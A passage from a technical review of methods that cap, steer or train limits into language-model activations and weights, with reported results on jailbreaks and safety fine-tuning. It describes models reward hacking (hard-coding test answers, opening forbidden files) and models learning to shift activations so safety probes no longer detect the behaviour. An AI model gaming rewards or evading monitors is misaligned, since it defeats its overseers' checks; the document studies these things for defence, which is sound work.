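This formula sets a lower limit, which other researchers call a floor, even though the word "capping" suggests an upper one. Replacing min with max gives an upper limit.

When v has length one, the formula is a projection. It is a hard constraint on one direction and leaves thousands of others free. The constraint holds only at the layer where the provider applies it. Lu and colleagues had to cap several adjacent layers at once to get a useful effect, presumably because each layer adds to the residual stream.

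### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues wanted a direction that measures how far a model is acting as the helpful "Assistant" its developers trained it to be, rather than as some other character. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as gamer and oracle, they collected 1,200 answers by combining five system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) with 240 questions. They collected another 1,200 answers from each model acting as itself.

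Lu and colleagues used a language model to rate how fully each answer stayed in character, then averaged the activations of the answers that fully did. The Assistant Axis at a given layer is the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation over the fully played roles. This is again a difference of means, with other characters in place of unsafe texts.

Several results suggest that the axis measures what it was meant to measure. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, was run on the role averages. The strongest direction had consultants and reviewers towards one end and ghosts and bards towards the other, with the default Assistant almost at the consultants' end. The cosine between this direction and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Pushing activations away from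 the Assistant also made the models more likely to adopt another identity. For example, when Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

Distance from the Assistant is only a rough guide to harm. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role in one turn and asked it a harmful question in the next. Its position on the axis in the first turn correlated moderately with harmful answers in the second (between 0.39 and 0.52). Answers near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. Further away, harmfulness depended on the character. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A floor on this axis therefore pushes the model away from harmless characters as well.

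Models can also leave the Assistant region without any attack. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the region during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about AI consciousness. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer.

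A model's persona may be less stable in longer coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations as coding agents in long sessions and found substantial persona drift in some of them. It evaluated the models' outputs, not their activations, so it is unclear whether the activations had moved along anything like the Assistant Axis or whether a floor would have helped.

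### Setting the limit, and what it achieved

To choose τ, Lu and colleagues projected 912,000 answers onto the axis and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability, and it is also roughly where the default Assistant's average answer lies. Because this floor is near the Assistant's typical value, capping probably raises many ordinary activations a little. That weakens the claim that capping acts only when something has gone wrong.

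The floor worked best on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Lu and colleagues tested it on 1,100 jailbreak prompts, each containing a persona likely to comply, such as an extremist, followed by a harmful question. Without the floor, the three models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of these prompts. When the same questions were asked without the persona, the models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

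Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks: IFEval (instruction following), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8K (mathematics) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). Some settings raised scores slightly. The 60% reduction is relative, so it would lower a rate of 65.3% to about 26% and a rate of 88.5% to about 35%, which means many of the jailbreaks still worked. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these same tests, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

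None of the four benchmarks measures fiction or role-play. A floor on this axis would probably harm those uses most, since requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues also replayed whole conversations with the floor applied. In one, a user grew attached to Llama and said they wanted to leave the world behind. The original model endorsed the idea, while the capped model recognised serious distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, the original Qwen told a user who believed they were awakening an AI that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the floor, it gave hedged answers and did not reinforce the delusion. When a user withdrew from everyone else, the original Qwen promised to be with them forever, while the capped one suggested other relationships. In a conversation about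 insider trading, capped Qwen kept its assigned role as an information broker but refused the harmful requests or offered ethical alternatives. The replays kept the user's messages fixed, so they don't show how a person would have reacted to the new answers.

The paper lists further limitations. None of the models was a frontier model, and none was run with reasoning (Qwen's thinking mode was off). The list of roles is probably incomplete, and language models played the users in the conversations used to measure drift. Lu and colleagues also think that a single straight line probably misses part of what makes up the Assistant, and that some of the persona is probably in the weights but doesn't show up in the activations.

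A threshold may also fail outside the conditions in which its developer set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared Qwen's default activations in other languages with the floor that Lu and colleagues had set in English, and found that the English thresholds do not transfer. Capping alters normal answers if a language's default lies below the English floor, and if the default lies far above it, the model can drift a long way before capping takes effect.

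*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sets a floor in another way, to keep a steered model writing coherent English. The floor is on the cosine between h and a direction for coherent English, so the length of h makes no difference. Its value is the midpoint between the tails of two distributions of cosines, one recorded when the model describes a concept and the other when it acts the concept out.

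### Several limits at once: the Safety Polytope

A single direction is unlikely to cover every kind of harm. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, therefore learn a set of limits that together enclose a safe region, the Safety Polytope. They first turn the activation h into 16,384 features f using a small network called the concept encoder, which multiplies h by a matrix and sets negative results to zero. The activation counts as safe if

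φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K.

Each inequality, called a facet, has a learned direction φₖ and a learned threshold ξₖ.

Chen and colleagues learn the facets from answers labelled safe or unsafe. The training loss adds a penalty when a safe example breaks any limit or comes within a set margin of one. It assigns each unsafe example to one facet and adds a penalty unless the example breaks that facet's limit by at least the margin. The method spreads unsafe examples across the facets to avoid relying on only a few, but many facets stayed inactive. The labels are coarse because every token of an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, including the harmless ones.

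Some facets specialised in particular kinds of harm, even though they were trained without category labels. On a dataset of sentences about child abuse, one facet responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying.

If an activation h₀ is outside the polytope, the correction step looks for the closest h that satisfies all the limits. Distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. In a small example without the encoder, the limits are h₁ ≤ 2 and h₁ + h₂ ≤ 3.5. The activation (3, 1) breaks both. Moving it to (2, 1) satisfies both at a distance of 1, and no shorter move would satisfy the first limit. The model then computes the next token from the corrected activation.

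The exact correction would be a hard constraint, but Chen and colleagues approximate it by taking 100 gradient steps on a sum of the distance and penalties for broken limits. This makes the constraint soft, because the result may still lie outside the polytope. The approximation also takes far more computation than activation capping, which uses one dot product and one addition per capped layer. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations at a layer, so its encoder has about 67 million weights, and each gradient step requires a forward and a backward pass through them. A hundred steps take about 13 billion multiplications, roughly twice as many as the model itself uses to produce a token.

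Chen and colleagues tested the correction at layer 20 of three small models against nine jailbreak methods. For each model, they trained the polytope on prompts from the three most effective methods, excluding Adaptive Attack, and held out a fifth of those prompts for testing. MMLU, the measure of ability, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In each pair of numbers, the first is without the correction and the second is with it.

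| Model | Attack success, average of nine methods | Attack success, Adaptive Attack only | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12.9% → 0.3% | 60% → 2% | 45.8% → 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% → 3.3% | 100% → 14% | 63.4% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% → 11.8% | 100% → 100% | 52.7% → 52.7% |

The average for Qwen2 is misleading because, with the correction, Adaptive Attack succeeded every time, while none of the other eight methods succeeded more than 1.5% of the time. Adaptive Attack is a published method that tailors its prompts to the target model. An informed attacker would also try tailoring them to the polytope, but Chen and colleagues do not report testing this.

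Some of the attacks' low success rates may also be due to incoherent answers, which are harmless but don't help anyone with a legitimate question. Chen and colleagues observed that the correction could make the output incoherent under many attacks, especially in Ministral. The models still wrote coherent text on ordinary prompts from MT-Bench, a conversation test.

A classifier can accurately detect unsafe activations without indicating which way to move them to make the answer safe. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network of the same size to tell safe activations from unsafe ones. For Llama-2, it was right 97.3% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the polytope. But when they used the network to steer activations, it reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, only from 30.0% to 27.1%. The polytope reduced it to 0.4%.

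The concept encoder also made a large difference. In Ministral, the average attack success rate was 51.5% without the encoder and 1.7% with it. Adding facets also helped, up to about 20 for Llama-2 and 30 for the other two models.

A provider could have the model refuse whenever an activation leaves the polytope, instead of correcting the activation. In Ministral, this stopped Adaptive Attack completely, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.4% to 28.5% because the model refused harmless questions. A false alarm does much less harm when it triggers a small correction instead of a refusal.

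### Caps and floors against reward hacking

Limits on activations can also target misbehaviour that no user asked for. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (October 2026), Meek, Cox and colleagues applied such limits to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the answer to a faulty test. The model worked as an agent for up to 120 turns.

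To find a direction for hacking, they used transcripts in which a language model had labelled the passages where Qwen hacked or explicitly declined to. They took the average activation of the hacking passages relative to the rest of the same transcript, did the same for the declining passages, and subtracted the second direction from the first. Projections onto the result were volatile just before a hack, and Meek and colleagues suspected that brief spikes predict hacking better than a high average. An upper limit is a natural way to remove spikes:

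h ← h − max(0, ⟨h, v⟩ − τ)·v.

They also gave the model a written list of principles against reward hacking and found the direction that its activations take when its reasoning cites these principles. They then set a floor that keeps activations above a minimum along this direction, even when the list is no longer in the prompt. All the interventions act at layer 35, on the model's reasoning tokens.

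The table lists each method's results from its weakest setting to its strongest. "Honest" is the share of corrupted tasks on which the model submitted a solution that followed the instructions, and "solved" is the share of the original, uncorrupted tasks that it completed.

| Intervention | Hacked | Honest | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Principles in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
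| Upper limit, hacking direction | 10% to 0% | 67% to 85% | 75% to 73% |
| Constant push away from hacking | 3% to 0% | 80% to 77% | 72% to 70% |
| Floor, principle-citing direction | 22% to 10% | 50% to 58% | 82% to 73% |
| Constant push towards citing principles | 3% to 3% | 80% to 83% | 72% to 68% |
| Constant push, direction found by optimisation | 0% to 0% | 88% to 95% | 77% to 72% |

Meek and colleagues argue that limits should be better than constant pushes because they make smaller changes, act on fewer tokens and have more predictable effects. The results do not yet show a practical advantage. Upper limits and constant pushes both nearly eliminated hacking. The best results came from pushing along a direction that the researchers had trained to make honest statements more likely and hacking statements less likely. At an intermediate strength, this push removed all hacking while the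 model solved 82% of the original tasks. Lower limits did clearly worse than the other methods.

Each rate comes from only 30 tasks run twice, so one attempt changes a rate by 1.7 percentage points, and most of the differences in the last column could be chance. The hacking direction may also capture behavior other than hacking. The model usually declined to hack just before submitting its work, so moving its activations away from hacking also made it more ready to finish.

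The same vectors reduced hacking on 309 questions outside programming, at new strengths that Meek and colleagues chose using another 91 questions. Without steering, 42% of the answers were hacks and 4% were degenerate, meaning broken or meaningless. The strongest upper limit, along a direction re-optimised for this setting, cut hacks to 18% and doubled degenerate answers to 8%. The strongest constant push cut hacks to 6% and raised degenerate answers to 11%.

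On the programming tasks, a list of principles in the prompt worked about as well as steering the activations. Meek and colleagues argue that steering is more robust because users can undo a prompt. When they added one sentence telling the model to disregard any rule that kept it from passing the tests, most of the benefit of the principles disappeared. They did not try the same sentence on the steered models, so their claim that steering is more robust remains untested.

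### Steering only when a detector calls for it

Conditional steering keeps the push but applies it selectively. An early method, CAST, compares the activations of the prompt with a chosen direction, and if they are similar enough it switches the push on for the whole answer. The method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues makes the decision token by token. A small classifier at each layer estimates the probability g that an activation t resembles those from undesired texts, and the model continues with

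(1 − g)·t + g·T(t),

where T(t) is the activation after the full push. If the full push adds 0.5v and g is 0.1, the token moves by only 0.05v.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that this method reduced toxic language more than CAST and two other conditional methods did, while preserving more of the model's ability. The gate doesn't bound the result, as a floor or a cap would. If the classifier misses a token, that token's activation stays unchanged, however far along v it lies.

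### Use in deployed models

No developer appears to have said publicly that it caps activations in a model it offers to customers, though a company could do so without announcing it. Lu and colleagues call bringing such interventions into production an open challenge. Some of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Anthropic's own post about the Assistant Axis presents it as research on open-weight models. Reading activations is closer to everyday use than changing them. Meek and colleagues cite work on production systems that use simple classifiers on a model's activations to detect misuse such as cybercrime.

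## Building activation limits into the weights through training

Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the code that caps or steers its activations. Some researchers therefore apply the limits during training and hope that the trained weights will keep the activations within bounds without that code.

Developers also have a reason to train limits into the weights that doesn't depend on who runs the model. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out that many settings of the weights reach the same training loss while relying on different concepts, so minimising the loss doesn't favour the settings developers want. Adding a limit on the model's internals can. Most of these researchers work at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In its essay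 *intentional design*, Goodfire expects most of the benefit to come in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, because most of the model's internal structure already exists by then and only needs shaping.

In exchange, the developer gives up the hard constraint of a cap, which keeps activations at its layer within bounds for every prompt. A trained model has only learned to stay within bounds on its training data, and nothing forces it to do so on other inputs.

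### Turning a floor into a training loss

The most direct method is to write the floor as a penalty. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* does this with its floor for coherent English, using the loss term

L = max(0, τ − cos(h, s)),

averaged over several layers, where s is the direction for coherent English and τ is the floor. If τ is 0.3 and the cosine is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2. At or above the floor the penalty is zero, and this term leaves the weights alone.

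The researchers trained a LoRA adapter to make Qwen3-14B describe behaviour that earlier fine-tuning had hidden in it. A second loss term pulled activations towards a direction for the hidden behaviour, and the floor stopped the model from showing the behaviour instead of describing it, for example by answering in French rather than reporting that it sometimes does. Without either term, the self-reports collapsed. Steering with the same components at run time did not reproduce the effect on the one dataset tested, so building a limit in through training can do more than save computation.

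### Supplying or removing a direction during fine-tuning

Preventative steering deliberately adds the unwanted direction during training. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use a difference of means to find directions for traits such as malice, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and making up facts. They add mv to a model's activations while fine-tuning it on data that would teach it the trait, and stop adding it when training ends.

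A small example shows why this counterintuitive method can work. Let c be the component along v that the weights produce, and let m be the component that steering adds. Suppose the training answers are most likely when the total is 2, and let the loss be ½(c + m − 2)². Without steering, m = 0, and training raises c from 0 to 2, so the model acquires the trait. With m = 2, the loss is already at its minimum, and c stays at 0. With m = 3, training lowers c to −1, away from the trait, so the steering strength matters.

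Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that, in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this limited the growth of the traits and reduced general ability less than steering the model away from them after training did.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) removes a direction v from the activations h during training by replacing h with h − v(v·h). The finished model runs without this change. Because later layers never receive the component along v during training, the model cannot lower its loss by increasing that component. Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. It cut misaligned answers about tenfold without reducing performance on the training task.

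Removing a direction doesn't remove the incentive to use the concept, however. Fel and colleagues show this in a model with two linear layers. The first layer computes Wx from the input x, a fixed projection P removes the unwanted direction, and an output vector w reads what remains. Let u be the column of W that responds to the unwanted feature x•, and let δ be the prediction error. Training then changes u at the rate

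du/dt = −(Pw)·E(δx•).

If the feature helps to predict the answer, removing it with the projection immediately makes the error correlate with it. The column u then grows along Pw, a direction that already affects the output. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and a projection that deletes the first coordinate, Pw is (0, 0.8), so the feature reappears in the second coordinate. In a simulation, the feature's correlation with one coordinate of the projected activations rose from 0.02 to 0.61. Concept ablation should therefore be most reliable when the model can do the task without the unwanted concept. A model can write insecure code without general malice, which may be why ablation worked in that case.

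Fel and colleagues also compared preventative steering with other methods in a case where filtering the data had failed. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to teach a model which one to prefer. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the examples sycophantic, yet after training the model abandoned its answers more often when a user objected. Removing 30,000 pairs helped only slightly. Preventative steering did better, and a penalty on the square of

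(∇s·v)(h·v)

did better still. Here s measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. The first factor is the effect on s of a small change along v, and the second is the amount of v already in the activation. The penalty kept sycophancy near its level before DPO and preserved nearly all the gain in ability. It also worked on models of 13 and 32 billion parameters.

This penalty restricts what the model relies on, so in principle the concept can stay in the activations as long as it doesn't affect the answer. But the product is also zero when h·v is zero. In an experiment with an image classifier, the network reduced the same kind of penalty by no longer representing the concept at all.

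### Circuit breakers

An earlier method acts on harmful internal states wherever they lie. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, keep a frozen copy of the model and train a LoRA adapter on two sets of text. If h₀ is the frozen copy's activation and h the trained model's, the loss is

a·max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text, plus b·‖h − h₀‖ on harmless text.

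The first term falls to zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. The second term keeps activations on harmless text from changing. Over time, a decreases and b increases, so training first disrupts the harmful activations and then repairs any damage to the rest.

The method only drives the activations for harmful prompts out of the region that used to produce harmful answers. It doesn't define a safe region for them to move into, so the output may be a refusal or nonsense. Zou, Phan and colleagues reported that the method cut the average success rate of attacks by 87% in Mistral-7B and 90% in Llama-3-8B with very little loss of general ability, though later tests with stronger attacks were less favourable.

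### Limiting weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, hold that a limit on weights alone, or on activations alone, leaves a way around it. They consider one layer with output y = f(Wh), where f is a simple function applied to each entry, and approximate the effect of fine-tuning as

Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔWh₀).

The subscript 0 marks values before fine-tuning, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose f changes nothing, W₀ = 2, h₀ = 1, ΔW = 0.1 and Δh = 0.5. The formula gives 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1. (The exact change is 1.15, since the approximation drops the product ΔWΔh.)

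If training holds activations in place only on a set of reference prompts, the weights can still change in ways that affect activations on other prompts. Fixing the weights of a single layer doesn't stop it from passing on a shift in its input. But for a given prompt, that input changes only if fine-tuning has changed earlier weights, so a tight enough limit on the weights of every layer would also limit the activations.

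Coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC) restricts only the last weight matrix of the feed-forward block in intermediate layers. It leaves attention weights free, so activations can still shift, and the activation constraint limits that shift.

To limit the weights, CWAC builds the same kind of projection as GuardSpace, using the inputs that reach a weight matrix when the aligned model refuses harmful prompts. GuardSpace places the projection in front of a LoRA adapter, whereas CWAC trains the matrix itself and multiplies each gradient by the projection. But the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that then rescales the step for each weight separately. This rescaling may move the final step outside the allowed subspace, so the limit may be looser than intended.

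For the activations, CWAC uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. Peng and colleagues trained it on about 100 million tokens, 30% from ordinary web text and 70% from harmful prompts that the aligned model refused. They then chose the 100 features that they considered most critical for safety, based on harmful prompts, and recorded their values in the aligned model. During fine-tuning, the loss includes

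λ × the average squared distance between the current and recorded feature values,

with λ = 0.5. This is a soft constraint, and it leaves the other features free to adapt to the task. The features are a proxy, since one that is active whenever the model refuses might represent the refusal or merely the subject of the prompt.

The main experiment used harmless fine-tuning data for judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news and solving grade-school mathematics problems. For Llama-2-7B, the average harmful score was 52.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 18.9% with AsFT and 10.8% with CWAC. Accuracy was 85% with both ordinary fine-tuning and CWAC. For Gemma-2-9B, CWAC reduced the harmful score from 42.2% to 10.1%, and accuracy rose from 90.7% to 91.6%. When the task was medical questions, however, two other methods gave Gemma lower harmful scores than CWAC's 12.6%.

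A separate set of runs tested the two limits one at a time. The figures are averages over the same three tasks.

| Limit | Llama-2-7B: harmful score | Llama-2-7B: accuracy | Gemma-2-9B: harmful score | Gemma-2-9B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 82.8% | 48.7% | 85.0% |
| Weights only | 14.5% | 80.1% | 17.0% | 82.8% |
| Activations only | 19.6% | 82.9% | 20.0% | 82.5% |
| Both | 12.8% | 84.4% | 10.1% | 87.7% |

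The paper prints an average of 17.8% for Llama-2 with only the weights limited, but the three task scores average 14.5%. Either limit alone achieved most of the reduction. Adding the second helped Gemma considerably and Llama-2 only a little. In Mistral-7B, limiting only the weights gave a lower harmful score (19.3%) than limiting both weights and activations (23.8%). Combining the limits may often be better, but these results do not support the claim that it is necessary.

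Peng and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B solved 71% of the GSM8K mathematics problems after ordinary fine-tuning, whereas earlier papers that trained the same chat model on these problems reported 24% to 42%. Peng and colleagues also found that 52% of answers were unsafe after this training on harmless data, compared with 3% to 21% in the earlier papers. Different scoring or training settings could account for some of this, but the differences are large enough that the results need an independent check.

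A larger share of harmful data and a higher learning rate (the size of each training step) both weakened the protection. With Llama-2 and the film reviews, the harmful score under CWAC rose from 10.5% when 5% of the data was harmful to 30.8% when half was. In another test, raising the learning rate increased the score from 35% to 68%. The method adds less than 10% to training time, not counting the autoencoder, which took 6.5 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

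### Using internal probes as a reward

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. A developer can include the probe's score in the reward instead of holding chosen features in place. Training then lowers or raises the score without the developer specifying how. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes an early version of this method that reduced made-up facts and left the probe usable as a monitor.

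In November 2026, Fel and colleagues applied the idea to reward hacking. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on puzzles in which it had to reach a target number using given numbers. One file contained the puzzle, and a second contained the exact target. The instructions prohibited opening the second file but gave a range whose lowest number was always the target, so the model could earn full reward without opening that file.

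For each attempt they took the highest value of v·h over its tokens at layer 19, where v was a direction for reward hacking. They standardised this value within a group of 32 attempts and subtracted a multiple of it from the reward:

new reward = r − λ(M − mean of M) / (standard deviation of M),

where r is the ordinary reward and M the highest value. If M averages 2 in a group with a standard deviation of 0.5, an attempt with M = 3 is two standard deviations above the mean and loses 0.8 with λ = 0.4. They reduced λ when rewards within the group varied little.

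Under ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty along a random direction made no difference. With the probe penalty, the model nearly stopped opening the file within about ten updates and eventually solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. Discarding the attempts in which it opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

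The effect carried over to chess puzzles, which none of the models had trained on. Each puzzle came with a forbidden file containing the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of the puzzles, the model with ordinary training on the number puzzles in 99%, and the models trained with a probe penalty in at most 0.4%. The models trained with a probe penalty solved between 48% and 71% of the puzzles without opening the file, compared with 26% for the original model. This is a modest test of generalisation, because both environments consist of a puzzle and a file that the model must not open.

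### Whether the model learns to satisfy the probe alone

Many researchers object to this kind of training because a model may learn to lower the probe's score without giving up the behaviour. The developer could then no longer rely on the probe to detect the behaviour. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about Goodfire's earlier work, raises this worry. Booth writes in the TIME report *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the worry has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers.

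A penalty can make high-scoring text less likely or change the activations that the same text produces. It changes those activations directly only when gradients pass through the probe's score. Fel and colleagues tested training with and without these gradients on the number puzzles, by feeding recorded attempts from the original model into the trained ones. With the gradients, the original probe's accuracy at recognising a forbidden action fell from 98% to 57%, close to guessing. Without them, it was still 87% to 90%. In both cases, a newly fitted linear probe was right at least 97% of the time.

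They respond to the objection by arguing that the concept moves in ways researchers can study and follow. If it moves to a new direction, a refitted linear probe finds it. If it moves into a nonlinear pattern, a nonlinear probe at the same layer can still detect it. They accept that other forms of evasion may exist.

The same contrast appeared in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters trained to avoid harmful answers. On one set of harmful requests, an automatic grader gave the models average harm scores of about 0.7 before training, on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier method that sends gradients through a probe lowered the scores to 0.16 and 0.19. A reward computed by running the generated text through a frozen copy of the original model lowered both to 0.01. With this reward, the original probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful answer above a random safe one, fell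 from 0.87 to about 0.85, compared with 0.64 and 0.52 for the earlier method. But the models trained with this reward also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests that sounded dangerous, up from 2%.

Longer training gave less reassuring results. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUROC in the Mistral model was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. A refitted probe still reached at least 0.83. With the frozen copy, the probe stayed more accurate, but the model's text deteriorated into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which satisfied the training signal by earning low harm scores.

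Refitting the probe works better for monitoring than for training. In a small simulated network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly found the unwanted feature's current direction and removed it. When they did this at least every ten steps, a linear probe could hardly detect the feature, yet the network still used it and reached 80% accuracy, close to the best possible 80.6%. Training had moved the feature into a nonlinear pattern, which a nonlinear probe detected almost perfectly. A developer who trains against each new probe may therefore need increasingly complex probes. Refitting also requires labelled examples of the behaviour. In the puzzle experiment these came from the original model, so they cannot show whether a probe would detect a new kind of cheating produced by training.

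Keeping gradients out of the score may not be enough. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, learned to shift its activations away from a probe under ordinary reward penalties. Better-designed monitors did reduce hacking.

Booth reports that the models in Goodfire's tests were roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel told TIME that larger models should represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes easier to build. Cleaner representations might equally make evasion easier to learn. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their mostly favourable results on monitoring will hold at frontier scale.

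## Regions of parameter space with a mathematical guarantee

Researchers judge most limits on weights and activations by testing a sample of weight settings and prompts. Some researchers would call a region "safe" only if someone has proved that every model in it passes the test.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that sampling random directions can miss a harmful one. They moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in random directions and concluded, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of directions leave its safety score unchanged for some distance. They then used optimisation to look for the worst direction. When they moved the weights in the direction they found, the model lost its safety and its other abilities at the smallest distance they tried. They argue that fine-tuning on harmful data moves the weights in nearly this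 direction.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add that without a guarantee in advance, a developer has to test a model again after every update, which may cost too much or require data the developer no longer has. They cite guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that allows planned updates to models in medical devices if the maker can show beforehand that the updates are safe. They also note that sophisticated attackers have defeated several heuristic defences, which they see as the start of an arms race that only proof could end.

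### Safe update mechanisms

An update mechanism M is any procedure that takes the current weights θ and a dataset D′ and returns an update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call it δ-safe if

for every D′: E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ.

As before, φ is a score for which lower is better, and δ is the worst acceptable average. The average is over inputs from the task the model can already do, not over the new data. The condition therefore doesn't require the model to learn anything from D′, and it couldn't, because D′ may be any dataset, including one an adversary has designed.

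They use the term "locally invariant domain" for a safe region T, in which every model scores δ or better on average. A mechanism that always returns a model in T is δ-safe. If T is the trivial region {θ}, the mechanism must ignore the data and leave the weights unchanged.

The researchers therefore look for the largest such region. Suppose a model has one weight, now at 1, and the best value for a new task would be 1.5. If T is the interval [0.9, 1.2], training can get no closer than 1.2, whereas the interval [0.5, 2] would let it reach 1.5. But a large region isn't always useful, since it may extend far only in directions that don't help with the new task.

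### Bounding every model in a box

The method uses boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit, because nobody can search through all possible shapes of region. A box for 1,000 weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners, so even a box can't be checked model by model. Interval bound propagation instead passes ranges through the network to compute a range that contains the output of every model in the box.

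If the first layer multiplies an input x = 2 by a weight in [0.9, 1.2], the product lies in [1.8, 2.4]. If the next layer multiplies this by a weight in [−0.1, 0.3], the lowest possible result is −0.1 × 2.4 = −0.24 and the highest is 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72. The range is 0.6 wide after the first layer and 0.96 after the second. A third layer with a weight in [0.9, 1.2] would widen it to about 1.15.

In this chain the bounds are exact, because some choice of weights produces each endpoint. Interval bounds become too wide when the same quantity reaches the output by two routes. Suppose two units both copy the first result, which lies in [1.8, 2.4], and the output is the difference between them. The true output is always 0, but interval propagation treats the copies as unrelated and returns [−0.6, 0.6]. Deep networks have many such routes, so the overestimates build up from layer to layer.

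For a classifier, the worst case combines the lowest possible score for the correct answer with the highest possible score for every other answer. If the correct answer's score lies in [1.8, 2.4] and the only other answer's score lies in [−0.24, 0.72], every model in the box gets the example right, because 1.8 is more than 0.72. If the other answer's score could reach 2.0, the method would count an error even if no model in the box makes one. This overcounting makes the certificate too pessimistic, but it remains sound.

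The calculation takes at most about four times as much compute as running the network once. The looseness of the bounds is a greater obstacle. Uncertainty in an early weight passes through every later layer, so the box must be very narrow for early weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks the early layers may end up effectively frozen, and only weights near the output would have room to change. Their version also assumes that activation functions never fall as their input rises. Many language models use functions that fall over part of their input range, such as GELU and SiLU, and these would need a modified rule.

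### Growing the box and projecting onto it

To find a large box that still passes, the method looks for a balance point of

size of T + λ(δ − average worst-case score over T),

where λ ≥ 0 sets the price of breaking the limit. The search alternates between two steps. One moves the sides of the box to increase the whole expression. The other raises λ while the worst-case score is above δ and lowers it while the score is below. A high λ makes the box shrink, and a low one lets it grow. (The paper prints both steps with the opposite sign, which would fit the negative of this expression.) A further step keeps θ inside the box.

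Accuracy changes in jumps and gives the search no gradient to follow, so the search uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The search may also finish slightly over the limit. For both reasons, the last step computes the worst-case accuracy of the finished box and certifies the box only if that accuracy is high enough. Because the proof depends on this final check, a poor search can produce a small box but can't cause a false certificate.

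In one run the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that left the most room for learning the next task had appeared early. The later growth seems to have widened the ranges allowed for weights with little effect on the output, while the weights that the next task needed stayed almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save the box periodically, certify each saved version and stop early.

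Enforcing a box is simple. A provider trains in any way it likes and then projects the result onto the box by clamping any weight outside its interval to the nearest end. If there are several certified boxes, the provider can project onto the nearest one or the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch of data. Safe LoRA also projects updates, but without a proof that the models it allows are safe.

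### From a sample to a guarantee

The definition concerns the average over all inputs that the task might produce, whereas a provider has only a finite sample. Hoeffding's inequality covers the difference. For a score between 0 and 1 and a sample of N independent examples, the true average exceeds the measured one by more than

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

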